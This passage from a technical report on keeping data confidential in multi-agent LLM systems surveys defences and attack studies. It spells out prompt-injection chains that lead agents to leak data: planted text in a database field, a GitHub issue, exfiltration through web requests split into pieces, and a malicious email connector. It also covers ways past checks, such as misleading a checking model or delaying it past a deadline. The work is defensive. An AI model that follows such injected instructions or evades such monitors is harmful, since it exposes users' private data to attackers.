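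Researchers disagree about how strong FIDES's protection is. Stanley and colleagues list it among the systems that guarantee limits on disclosure, but note that it relies on correct labels and a trusted model. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) write that the language model enforces all of FIDES's policies, so they expect it to fail when a request confuses the model, though they did not include FIDES in their experiments. Before adopting FIDES, a company should find the code that blocks a forbidden tool call and confirm that no model can skip it.

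### Permissions for each item and recipient

GAAP needs fewer trusted parts than the designs above. Stanley and colleagues assume that an attacker sees everything the model receives, controls everything it outputs, and may run some of the outside services. They also treat the model's provider as an outsider, so private data can't go to the model without permission.

They designed GAAP for one person's assistant, so the furniture company would have to fill in the permissions from its order database. An answer to a customer would then go through these steps:

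1. The model writes a plan in a small language in which every instruction is either a tool call or an "if".
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When it looks up order 5512, it labels the result with the source of the data.
3. Every later instruction that uses the result inherits the label.
4. When the plan tries to send an email, a description of the email tool, called an annotation, tells the interpreter to treat the recipient's address as the outside party. The interpreter checks whether that party may have data with that label.
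5. If there is no stored answer, GAAP asks a person and can save the reply for next time.
6. After sending the email, GAAP records the disclosure. If a later call to the same party could return the data, GAAP labels that result as well.

A permission covers all the data under one label. If the lookup returns the full customer record, permission to send the delivery date also allows sending the note about late payment. As with ACE, the company needs a lookup tool that returns only the two permitted fields.

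GAAP's interpreter also covers a leak that tracking labels only on values can miss. Suppose a plan opens one web page if the customer has a late-payment note and a different page if not. Neither address contains the note, but the owner of the pages can tell from the visit whether the note exists. This would fail the two-run comparison. GAAP adds the note's label to every instruction between the "if" and the point where the two branches meet again, so opening either page requires permission to reveal the note. If the interpreter blocks a call, it returns an error with the same label and continues with the plan, because an outsider could learn something from seeing the agent stop.

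The researchers tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks and seven prompt injections from earlier work, and none of the attacks succeeded. They also tested two defences that rely on a model's judgement. In one, a second model reads the agent's context and approves or rejects each tool call. In the other, called Conseca, an isolated model writes a policy from trusted information only. Five of the seven attacks succeeded against each of these defences on at least some tasks, so judging a disclosure correctly is evidently still hard for a 2026 model. However, stopping seven existing attacks is weak evidence that GAAP would stop an attacker who has studied it, so the case for GAAP depends more on whether its interpreter and annotations are correct.

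GAAP completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and about 10% fewer on AgentDyn. Running both benchmarks cost $80.78 with GAAP and $28.25 with the undefended agent, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28. Most of the extra cost comes from the model writing branches that the agent never uses. Users had to answer 1.5 questions per task on average with GAAP, or 3.8 if it could not reuse earlier answers, compared with 0.2 with Conseca. Conseca needs fewer answers because it often lets its model classify a disclosure as safe without asking the user.

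GAAP does not protect private data that someone types into the prompt, and an outsider can see when requests arrive and in what order. It also does not stop an attacker from changing what the agent does, as long as no private data leaves without permission. A hostile email might therefore make the Sender give a customer the wrong answer, which would be a problem for the company but would not violate the confidentiality claim.

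### Who decides what to release

CaMeL and GAAP check labels against recipients, which works if someone has already decided who may have each item. But many assistants have to write free text to people no policy mentions, and then someone or something has to judge whether each message reveals too much.

Shim and colleagues compared two ways to make that judgement. In their scenario, a personal assistant holds sensitive facts about someone, such as a medical diagnosis, and an outsider tries to get them through ordinary conversation. The study assumes the tools are trustworthy and leaves out prompt injection. In the first arrangement, the agent's instructions require it to verify who is asking, request the data owner's consent, and wait for a reply. An automated search that tested attacks and defences against each other produced one defence of this kind, which leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of sensitive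 items under the attacks from that search.

The researchers then tried requests that don't look like requests for information. In one, the outsider asks the agent to contribute to a shared document. Another asks it to tidy a list that mixes true and false facts, so that the entries it keeps reveal which are true. A third splits the request and the disclosure between email and a shared page. Against the same defence, these produced leak rates of 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8%. The agent had rules for requests for private data, but it often didn't recognise these as such requests.

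In the second arrangement, a system called FlowSeal, ordinary code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. The agent can't skip this step, even when the call appears only to tidy a list. The code tracks which protected records the agent has read and looks up the recipient. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the records and the proposed message to a separate model, which replies only "safe" or "blocked". Leak rates for the three attacks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-tidying attack leaked 34.7% of items under an existing defence that asks a model to assess each flow, and none under FlowSeal.

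"Code-enforced" describes only part of FlowSeal, because a model still makes the final judgement about content. The researchers measured how much each part contributes by switching parts off and repeating the shared-document attack:

| Version of FlowSeal | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
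| Checking model always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checking model always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Forcing a check in code does little good if the check approves everything, and makes the assistant useless if the check rejects everything. The benefit comes from running the check every time and keeping it separate from the conversation that misled the agent. Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checking model wrongly answers "safe", but that exception includes all the hard cases. They also suggest that an attacker might split one fact across several messages that each look harmless.

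FlowSeal also reduces legitimate disclosures. In another test, the data owner would agree to share if asked, so the correct outcome was disclosure. FlowSeal disclosed only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. The agents in the study ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared. Newer models might recognise more of the disguised requests, but GAAP's tests with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that relying on this would be unwise.

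Prompt injection is the furniture company's main threat, so the company should also be wary of FlowSeal's limits. The checking model reads the proposed message, and a hostile email might get the Sender to include text that misleads the checker too. For delivery questions, the company doesn't need a model's judgement. A program can compare the order's email address with the recipient's, insert the status and date into a fixed template, and reject everything else. A checking model is useful only if the company wants the Sender to write freely about a customer's record. The company would then have to replace "learns nothing except" in its claim with a measured error rate.

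| Design | Guarantee | Trusted base | Cost | Flows left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Apps exchange data only through the hub, subject to format checks and the user's permissions | Hub, host, app descriptions, user's judgement | About twice the time for queries with several apps (GPT-4) | Leaks within one app; anything the user approves |
| Dual LLM | Hostile text cannot add steps to the plan | User's request, planning model, controller | Tasks whose steps depend on the hostile text | Harmful values in permitted steps |
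| CaMeL | As Dual LLM, and tagged values reach only permitted recipients | User's request, planning model, interpreter, tags, policy | Fewer AgentDojo tasks completed; a reported 0% on AgentDyn | Private data in the request; anything the policy permits |
| ACE | Apps cannot alter the abstract plan, and labelled data goes only to apps with clearance | User's request, planning models, labels, plan checker, containers | 75.2% of benchmark tasks completed (GPT-4o and o3-mini) | Unlabelled data; misuse by an app with clearance; side channels |
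| FIDES | Labelled data goes only where the policy permits, provided that code performs the check | Planning model, labels, policy, tools | Labels spread as the agent reads more | Mislabelled data; earlier disclosures that return in a later task |
| GAAP | Each labelled item reaches only approved parties, even if an attacker controls the model | Interpreter, data stores, annotations, user's answers | 2.9 times the model cost and 6.7 times the time | Private data in the prompt; timing of requests; overly broad labels |
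| FlowSeal | Every outgoing tool call passes a check that the agent cannot skip | Interceptor, record labels, tools, checking model | 37% more time; about two-thirds of authorised disclosures missed | Checker errors; prompt injection; side channels |

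## Leaks through messages and memory that agents share

All of these designs still let agents pass work to each other, because agents that exchange nothing can't cooperate on a task. The furniture company's design has two routes for this, one from the Reader to Records and one from Records through the gate to the Sender. Suppose the company adds a third, a shared case file where all three agents can read and write notes on each conversation, so that customers don't have to explain their problem again each time they write.

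### Inspecting the permitted routes

An engineer can compare what each route needs to carry for the job with what it could carry, then work out what the receiving agent could do with the excess.

| Route | What the job needs | What else it could carry | What the receiver could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to Records | An order number and a question type | In free text, an instruction from a hostile email | Look up other customers' records |
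| Records to Sender, through the gate | An order status and a date | In free text, anything in the database | Mail it to a customer |
| Case file, from Records to Sender | Earlier questions and answers | Internal notes that never pass the gate | Mail them to a customer |
| Case file, from Records to Reader | Nothing | The same internal notes | Put them in the address of a web page |
| Case file, from Reader to Records | Earlier questions | A hostile instruction, stored until someone reads it | Follow it during a later customer's request |

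The case file undoes most of the separation, even though nobody changed an agent's tools or credentials. The table also shows that a message can do harm by carrying protected data to an outsider or by carrying an outsider's instructions to an agent that can reach the protected data.

### How often agents tell each other too much

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much unnecessary private data agents pass on. They had seen a scheduling agent send a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then return a harmless appointment confirmation. Checking only the confirmation would not have revealed the leak.

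Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task gives the agents 29 private fields, and two experts judged about three of them necessary. The researchers ran each task both with a single agent and with two agents, a coordinator and a worker. They used five models, all released in 2024, and obtained 4,979 usable traces (records of what the agents did).

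Data could leak through seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. The researchers measured three of these in every trace. They counted a channel as leaking if it contained at least one unnecessary private field.

| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Does not exist | 68.8% |
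| Shared memory | Does not exist | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of the traces, the final output was clean but the agents had overshared internally. Every trace that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so shared memory didn't raise the total number of traces with leaks. All five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs, but the rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overshared in 28.1% of its message traces and Mistral Large in 96.2%.

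In the main test, messages leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of traces) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%). In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The choice of tasks and the set-up probably explain more of this gap than the attacks in the main test do, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to the attacks. A company therefore shouldn't expect its own rate to be near the main test's 68.8%.

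The researchers looked for leaks in three stages:

1. A program searched for unique marker strings that they had planted in the data.
2. It then searched for recognisable formats, such as card numbers.
3. A small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, looked for paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code.

On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, the first stage found 8% of the leaks, the first two stages found 18%, and all three found 93.4%. A company that scans its agents' messages for card numbers would therefore miss most of this kind of oversharing. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because the model misses some paraphrases. But the full procedure also flagged 4.8% of harmless pieces, so the rates could instead be too high.

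### Exposure and exfiltration

Sending a medical record to an agent that doesn't need it exposes the record, but nobody outside the system has it yet. El Yagoubi and colleagues separate three levels of harm: breaking a rule against unnecessary sharing, making a later breach more likely, and an actual breach. Their benchmark measures the first, and they don't claim that every case of oversharing is a breach. Oversharing can still matter without a breach, since data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit how much personal data they use.

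If a claim concerns only outsiders, the final outputs are the most relevant row of the table, and the two-agent system did better there. This is some evidence for splitting agents, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers note that the coordinator also received more structured instructions, which may have made its answers shorter, and they didn't test the single agent with the same instructions.

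Tool inputs can also reach outsiders, because many tools belong to other companies. The researchers checked tool inputs in a sample of 100 tasks per model and found that agents sent unnecessary private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of them. If the concern is only leaks to outsiders, this is more worrying than the 68.8% for internal messages.

Internal messages matter to such a claim when the receiving agent might pass them on. The 68.8% is roughly how often an attacker who took over one of the two agents would find unnecessary private data in its messages. At the furniture company, the main claim doesn't list the Sender among the components that must work correctly, so the engineers have to assume that it may mail out anything it receives and treat every field that reaches it as released. They can be less strict about messages between two trusted components, provided that no outsider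 can read their logs.

### From one planted text to a breach

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which internal messages led to a breach. An orchestrator divides the user's request between two other agents and combines their answers. The database agent turns questions into database queries, and the notification agent sends emails. The database agent can't send email and the notification agent can't query the database, so neither could steal data alone.

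The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their Social Security numbers. Only privileged users may see the private table. If anyone else uses the system, the database agent can't open that table or even find out that it exists. An attacker without privileges therefore gains nothing by asking for the numbers, however cleverly she words the request. The attack instead waits for someone who has the privileges:

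1. The attacker gets a piece of text containing instructions into the public table, in a field for department names.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department someone works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text while looking up the answer, and follows it by fetching the Social Security numbers.
4. Its reply to the orchestrator contains the numbers and a request to send them to an address.
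5. The orchestrator passes the request to the notification agent, which emails the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as intended at every step. It checked whose request the agent was serving, and that person was allowed to see the private table, but it could not check whether she wanted to see it. The database agent was a confused deputy, and the orchestrator extended the problem to an agent that had never been exposed to the planted text.

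The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one that used the layout of the database and one that didn't. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. An attack counted as successful only if the correct numbers reached the correct address. The table gives the average number of questions per successful attack for the medium-sized database.

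| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
| o4-mini | No successes | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 runs, on the smallest database. Even that rate might not be low enough. Naik and colleagues point out that a one-in-500 chance could produce a leak within five days at a company of 100 people, which works out to one relevant question per person per day. The averages also understate what a selective attacker could do. On the largest database, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once in about four questions under one type of attack and once in 38 under another.

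Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this set-up and often identified the planted text as suspicious. The researchers suspect that its training had taught it to recognise suspicious email addresses, but they didn't test this. It did leak data when they removed the notification agent and changed the goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, where an attacker could collect them. With an orchestrator and a database agent, it leaked about once every 9 to 12 questions if the attack used the database layout. Without the layout, it leaked once every 78 to 500 questions, depending on the size of the database.

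When only part of the system used a more resistant model, the attacks' success depended on which part. With GPT-4.1 mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the other agents, attacks rarely succeeded. With the roles reversed, they succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in its reply, so Claude Sonnet 4 never saw the wording that might have made it suspicious. The furniture company should use its most resistant model for the Reader, but the separation shouldn't depend on that model.

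### The same attacks on newer models

Both studies used old models, from 2024 in AgentLeak and 2025 in OMNI-LEAK. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) ran versions of both benchmarks on three models from 2026. Without added protection, attacks on AgentLeak tasks exposed private data in 23.1% of cases with GPT-5.6 Terra, 24.9% with Muse Glimmer and 42.8% with Grok 4.3. These rates cover final outputs, messages, tool inputs and tool outputs, but not shared memory. They aren't directly comparable with the original 68.9%, but they show that newer models still expose private data.

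Naik and colleagues had not released their code or attacks when the new study began, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt the system from its description and wrote new attack texts. They scored each run from 0% for no exposure to 100% for complete theft. The average was 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Glimmer but 16.3% for Grok 4.3. The lower scores may be due to better models, weaker attack texts or both. Grok 4.3's score suggests that a company could become vulnerable to these leaks again just by switching to another current model.

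### Typed fields in place of free text

One way to limit what a route can carry is to replace free text with typed fields. Ordinary code then accepts only values of a specified kind, such as the order number and question type in the Reader's requests. A hostile email could still make the Reader send Records the wrong order number, but not an instruction.

The type has to be narrow. In OMNI-LEAK, the planted text was stored in a field for department names, so requiring the answer to be a "department name" wouldn't have helped if the code accepted any string. The code would have to check the answer against a list of real departments that the attacker can't edit. With that check, the database agent could still have fetched the Social Security numbers, but it couldn't have put them in its reply to the orchestrator.

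Kachuee and colleagues tested a looser kind of check. Their system, MAS-Guard, uses ordinary code to check which agents may talk to each other, which message formats they may use and which capabilities each one has. On AgentLeak, with GPT-5.6 Terra, these checks reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 23.1% to 22.8%. Kachuee and colleagues note that the attacks mostly used permitted routes and valid formats. A "format" here is a broad category such as plain text or JSON, a common format for structured data, so a valid JSON message can still contain a paragraph of stolen data. The result is therefore weak evidence about fields limited to a short list of permitted values.

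Narrow fields don't suit a warranty claim, where the agent needs the customer's own description of the damage.

### References in place of values

An agent can often send data to the right place without reading it by handling only a reference to the data, as in the Dual LLM and FIDES designs. If the orchestrator in OMNI-LEAK had received only a reference to the database agent's answer, it would not have read the request to email the numbers.

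The hidden value can still go to the wrong person. A deceived database agent could store the Social Security numbers under the reference, and if the user had asked to send the answer to an outside contractor, the notification agent would send the contractor those numbers. The code that fills in the value therefore needs to check the recipient too, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

Kachuee and colleagues built their own version of FIDES and compared it with MAS-Guard. They also used ACIArena, a benchmark in which hostile instructions spread from one agent to another. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with GPT-5.6 Terra.

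| Protection | AgentLeak | ACIArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| MAS-Guard's route, format and capability checks only | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| MAS-Guard's checks of message content only | 5.7% | 12.0% |
| Complete MAS-Guard | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| References (FIDES) | 0.0% | 1.2% |

References worked best on both benchmarks, and they also reduced the AgentLeak rate to zero with the other two models. However, AgentLeak is a limited test of how much references reduce task success, because the agents completed few of its harmless tasks even without protection. Muse Glimmer completed 18.0% without protection and 17.7% with references. The drop was clearer on the rebuilt OMNI-LEAK system, where Grok 4.3's success on legitimate tasks fell from 87.4% to 67.5%. Some of those tasks probably required the agent to read the data that the references hid.

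### Checking each message before release

If an agent has to send free text, another component can check each message and its recipient before delivery, as FlowSeal does for outgoing tool calls.

El Yagoubi and colleagues built a simple version that masked private fields not on the permitted list, in both messages and shared memory. On 120 test tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly on tasks where the agents had a legitimate reason to share the data. A stricter rule that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data reduced success to between 35% and 65% on another 50 tasks.

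When the researchers masked the internal messages, the rate of leaks in final outputs hardly changed, going from 8.2% to 8.1%. Masking therefore gave no measurable protection against leaks to outsiders in ordinary use. It would help if an attacker took over an agent, because there would be less to steal. In a separate test, a filter on final outputs cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%, so a company that wants to limit both kinds of leak needs both masking and a filter.

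MAS-Guard uses a language model, separate from the agents, to check the content of messages. The developer writes a "charter" for each agent that states its role and what it may send and receive, and the model compares each message with the charters of the sender and the receiver. In one AgentLeak case, an assistant sent a reviewer an ordinary draft letter with a Social Security number added. The charter check blocked the message, but MAS-Guard's other model-based checks, which look for hostile instructions and unintended actions, let the message through.

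Content checks accounted for most of the protection on AgentLeak, as the table shows, but the test conditions favoured them because Kachuee and colleagues generated the charters from each task's own list of permitted and forbidden fields. A company would have to write those lists itself, and the checks can enforce only what it includes. Even with complete lists, 17.0% of the AgentLeak attacks succeeded with Grok 4.3. The checks also wrongly blocked harmless requests, including one that contained only permitted fields.

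MAS-Guard also delivers a message if the checks on it aren't finished by a deadline, which was 45 seconds in the experiments. That keeps the agents working, but an attacker who can slow down the checks may be able to get past them. The furniture company's gate should hold a message until the check is complete.

### Protecting shared memory

A check on messages doesn't help if agents can leave data for each other somewhere else. Kachuee and colleagues assume that MAS-Guard can see and stop every exchange, and they did not test shared memory. The masking experiment covered memory, but its results combine memory and messages into one rate. So there is little evidence about how well any of these defences protects memory in particular.

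Memory also keeps data and instructions after the task that produced them ends. The planted text in OMNI-LEAK did nothing until a privileged user happened to ask a question that involved it. Similarly, a hostile instruction from a stranger's email could stay in a shared case file until Records reads the file for someone else.

The furniture company could get most of the benefit of the case file from a much smaller one. After each reply, ordinary code, not an agent, would save only the order number, the question type and the date. Each customer would have a separate file, and the code would open it only after matching the sender's address to the order. The Reader wouldn't need access. Records and the Sender could see that a customer had asked about the same delivery twice, but the file would have no field for a late-payment note or an instruction.

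The engineers can check the new file by extending the two-run comparison over several conversations. In each run, the agents answer one customer and then a second. The engineers change a secret in the first customer's record between runs but keep the second customer's emails the same. If the replies to the second customer differ in wording or frequency, the agents are still carrying data from one case to the next.

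## Tools and services that connect separated agents

Agents that never exchange messages can still be connected by a shared tool. Suppose the furniture company moves its customer records and email to one online help desk. It links all three agents to the help desk through a single connector, a program that passes an agent's requests to an outside service. The connector logs in with an administrator's key, so the Reader can get customer records through it despite having no password for them. The agents' contexts and machines haven't changed, but an attacker can now send a hostile email that gets the Reader to retrieve any record.

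### The confused deputy

The connector in this example is a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers for a caller that lacks them. The help desk checks only that the key is valid, and requests from Records and the Reader arrive under the same key, so it can't distinguish them. The usual remedy is to make each caller supply its own authority. If the connector uses each agent's own key for that agent's requests, the Reader's request for a customer record fails.

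A deceived agent is also a confused deputy. Separate keys restrict it to its own job but don't stop it from misusing the access that job allows. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, explains how this differs from the older problem, in which the deputy is unsure whom it is serving. An agent may know who its user is and still mistake an attacker's instruction for something the user wants, as the database agent did in the OMNI-LEAK attacks.

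A connector can also bring in hostile text through its tool descriptions, which the model has to read to know how to use each tool. The company that runs or supplies the connector may be dishonest, or an attacker may have broken into it.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says Anthropic introduced it in 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes.

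The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of its specification, divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model. It creates a separate client for each server, and the server is the connector. A typical tool call goes as follows:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each one.
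2. The host adds this information to the model's context, and the model uses it to choose a tool and fill in the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server carries it out, often by logging in to another company's system.
5. The host adds the result to the model's context.

Under the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host has to enforce this. This keeps connectors apart but does not separate two agents that use the same connector. The Reader and Records could run in different hosts on different machines, each with its own client, and still exchange data through the help desk.

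Schneider, a security consultant, points out that the protocol doesn't inherently identify which user a request is for. A server can identify the user by requiring a separate token for each one, but its developer has to build that in. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls can give the model a reference number to send back later. That number is in the model's context, so a deceived agent can copy it into a message. The server should therefore check who is making each request and never treat the number as a password.

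Steps 1 and 5 both give the model text written by outsiders. Kanellopoulos's *Tool Metadata Poisoning* describes how the model relies on tool descriptions to decide which tool to call and what to send it. A malicious description can therefore affect how an agent uses its other tools, as the dishonest taxi app did in the attack on IsolateGPT. According to the Model Context Protocol specification (2025), developers should treat such descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

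Servers can also label their tools to show, for example, whether a tool only reads data or whether it contacts outside systems. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers call these labels hints, because a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. For a guarantee that a tool can't exfiltrate data, they recommend network controls or sandboxing. They also argue that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

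### A trusted connector that returns hostile text

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official connector. The company, which sells security tools for agents, set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and put instructions for an agent in an issue on the public one. A user then asked Claude Opus 4, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request on the public one. This let anyone read the names of private projects, the account holder's salary and a plan to move to South America.

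The connector fetched the issue the agent requested, using permissions the user had granted, so GitHub could not have fixed the problem by correcting the connector's code. By default, the application asked the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one repository. A program outside the model blocks any call to a second repository, so an agent that has read an issue in a public repository can't then open a private one. An access key that works for only one repository has the same effect without an extra filter, but Invariant Labs, which sells such a filter, considers these keys too rigid for many tasks.

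Either version still fails if the private repository itself contains hostile text, for instance in a bug report pasted from a customer's email, because the agent could then send the repository's contents out through a different connector. GitHub's connector also has a read-only mode, which would have prevented the pull request. The protocol's maintainers report that about 17% of users turn this mode on. The rest may need the agent to save code it writes, which read-only mode doesn't allow.

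The furniture company's database has a similar weak point. Records never reads email, but a customer record may include delivery instructions that the customer typed. If the lookup tool returns the whole record, Records reads a stranger's text. The narrow lookup tool that the company would need for ACE or GAAP also prevents this attack, but the company needs a new tool for each new kind of question the agents have to answer.

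### Leaks that the agent's answer doesn't show

The pull request in the GitHub demonstration was public, so its owner could have noticed it. But Lan and colleagues at eBay studied leaks that leave no sign in the agent's answer. Their agent automatically previewed any link in the user's message, which always asked it to summarise a page. The agent had a tool for making web requests, and its context contained sensitive data such as an access key.

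The page contained an instruction for the agent to send that data to an attacker's server, either in one request or in four pieces. The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, its description for search engines, its main text or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

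In 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. The researchers ran that server themselves and used its record of incoming requests to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They did not rely on the agent's text because the agent can leak data in a tool call and then write a good summary. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have missed those leaks. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

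Splitting the data made the attack less reliable. Requests reached the server in 238 of the 240 runs where the attack called for a single request, but in only 185 of the 240 where it called for four pieces. The overall rate also counts runs in which only some of the pieces arrived. But splitting makes the traffic harder to inspect, because a four-character piece of a key can look like routine technical data, so a monitor has to compare requests to recognise the pattern.

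The researchers also tested defences against the version with the instruction in the main text, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages | 66.7% |
| Marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
| Blocking all addresses except an approved list | 0% |

With the approved list, the agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, and the filter blocked it every time. There were also no leaks with two other filters, which searched web addresses for secrets, but the agent made far fewer attempts in those runs, so that result is hard to interpret. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious addresses when one of the filters was active, but their description of the filter doesn't explain how the model would have known about it.

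The 88.1% figure is a poor estimate for a current product. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a small and old model, and deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the sensitive data in the model's context and giving it few instructions. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but they tested only one model. Anthropic's much lower success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 suggest the opposite, although Anthropic tested different attacks. However, the reason for checking network traffic doesn't depend on the model.

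The furniture company's Reader also opens links. A program could extract the links from each email and number them, so that the Reader asks for "link 2" and never writes an address. A deceived Reader then couldn't add stolen text to an address. It could still choose which link to open, and that choice could reveal a little about what else it has read. If a new Reader is started for every email, each one could reveal only the sender's own message.

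### A malicious connector

In September 2025, Koi, a security company, reported what it called the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. Someone had used its name on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and published 15 versions to build trust. Version 1.0.16 then sent a copy of every email to an outside server. Koi found that one added line of code put the attacker in the BCC field, which hid the copying from other recipients.

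The malicious version came out on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, followed on 26 September and independently confirms what the code did. The scale is much less certain. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and from that guessed that 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT counts about 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages, so its higher estimates deserve some caution.

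No separation between agents would have helped. Even if the agent had followed its instructions exactly and sent the right message to the right recipient, the connector would still have added the extra copy after receiving the call. The agent would have seen only that the email went out. At the furniture company, the gate would have approved the delivery date before the theft.

Pinning a connector means installing one exact version and refusing updates until someone has reviewed them. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the theft, but one that first installed the package at 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious version. The reviewer has to find the harmful line, which was line 231 of the file in this case, and should also check who published the package. Postmark had not published its own server on npm, so a reviewer who asked Postmark would have discovered the impostor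 at any version.

Pinning works only for software the company runs itself. Schneider notes that the operator of a remote connector can change its tool descriptions at any time, without the customer installing anything. The customer can save a copy of the approved descriptions and stop using the connector if the live descriptions change, but the code behind them may change without any visible difference.

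A company can also restrict a connector that runs on its own machine. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may otherwise run with the same privileges as the client, and recommends a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox would stop a malicious connector from reading the agent's files or contacting the attacker directly. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed access to the email service to do its job and sent the stolen emails through that same service.

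### One credential for several callers

Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT support and other internal work. AppOmni found that outside chat programs used the same secret across the platform to identify themselves, and that the platform accepted an email address as proof of which user was making a request. An outsider could therefore act as any user whose email address they knew, without a password or a second login step, and run AI agents with that user's permissions.

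AppOmni found this vulnerability before anyone was known to have used it. TechInformed reports that in October 2025 ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, and the GCVE entry for the flaw lists no exploitation. But the flaw shows how little a shared secret proves. The secret established only that a request came from some approved program, and ServiceNow identified the user by information that colleagues, customers and strangers may all know.

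A shared connector can leak data between users even without an attacker. In June 2025, the project-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to another's users (UpGuard, 2025). SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the problem to a logic flaw, so separate credentials might not have prevented it, because they help only if the server uses them to decide what to return.

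The connector's login process can create the same confusion. Suppose a connector links many applications to one calendar service and identifies itself to the calendar with a single ID. A user approves the connector once, and the calendar stores that approval in a cookie in the user's browser. If an attacker later registers a malicious application with the connector and gets the user to click a link, the calendar may skip the approval page because the cookie records the earlier approval. The protocol's security guide requires such connectors to get the user's consent separately for each application.

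The guide also forbids connectors from accepting a token issued for another service and passing it on. If they did, the receiving service would have trouble telling which program made the request, and a stolen token would work in more places. The guide recommends starting with permission for low-risk actions and adding others only when a task needs them, because anyone who steals a token that covers every file or every database can reach all of them.

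Each separated agent instance should have its own credential and, where possible, a different one for each task. The credential for answering a question about order 5512 should give access only to that order and expire within minutes. A proxy can hold the credential for the agent, as in the web version of Claude Code. The program that issues these credentials is part of the trusted base, since it decides which order each one gives access to.

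### Everything an approved service can contact

An approved list of addresses limits only where an instance can send data directly. If the Sender can contact an email service that delivers to any address, it can reach anyone who has email. The same is true of any service that accepts data from an instance and makes it available elsewhere.

| Approved service | What the instance can do there | Who may receive the data |
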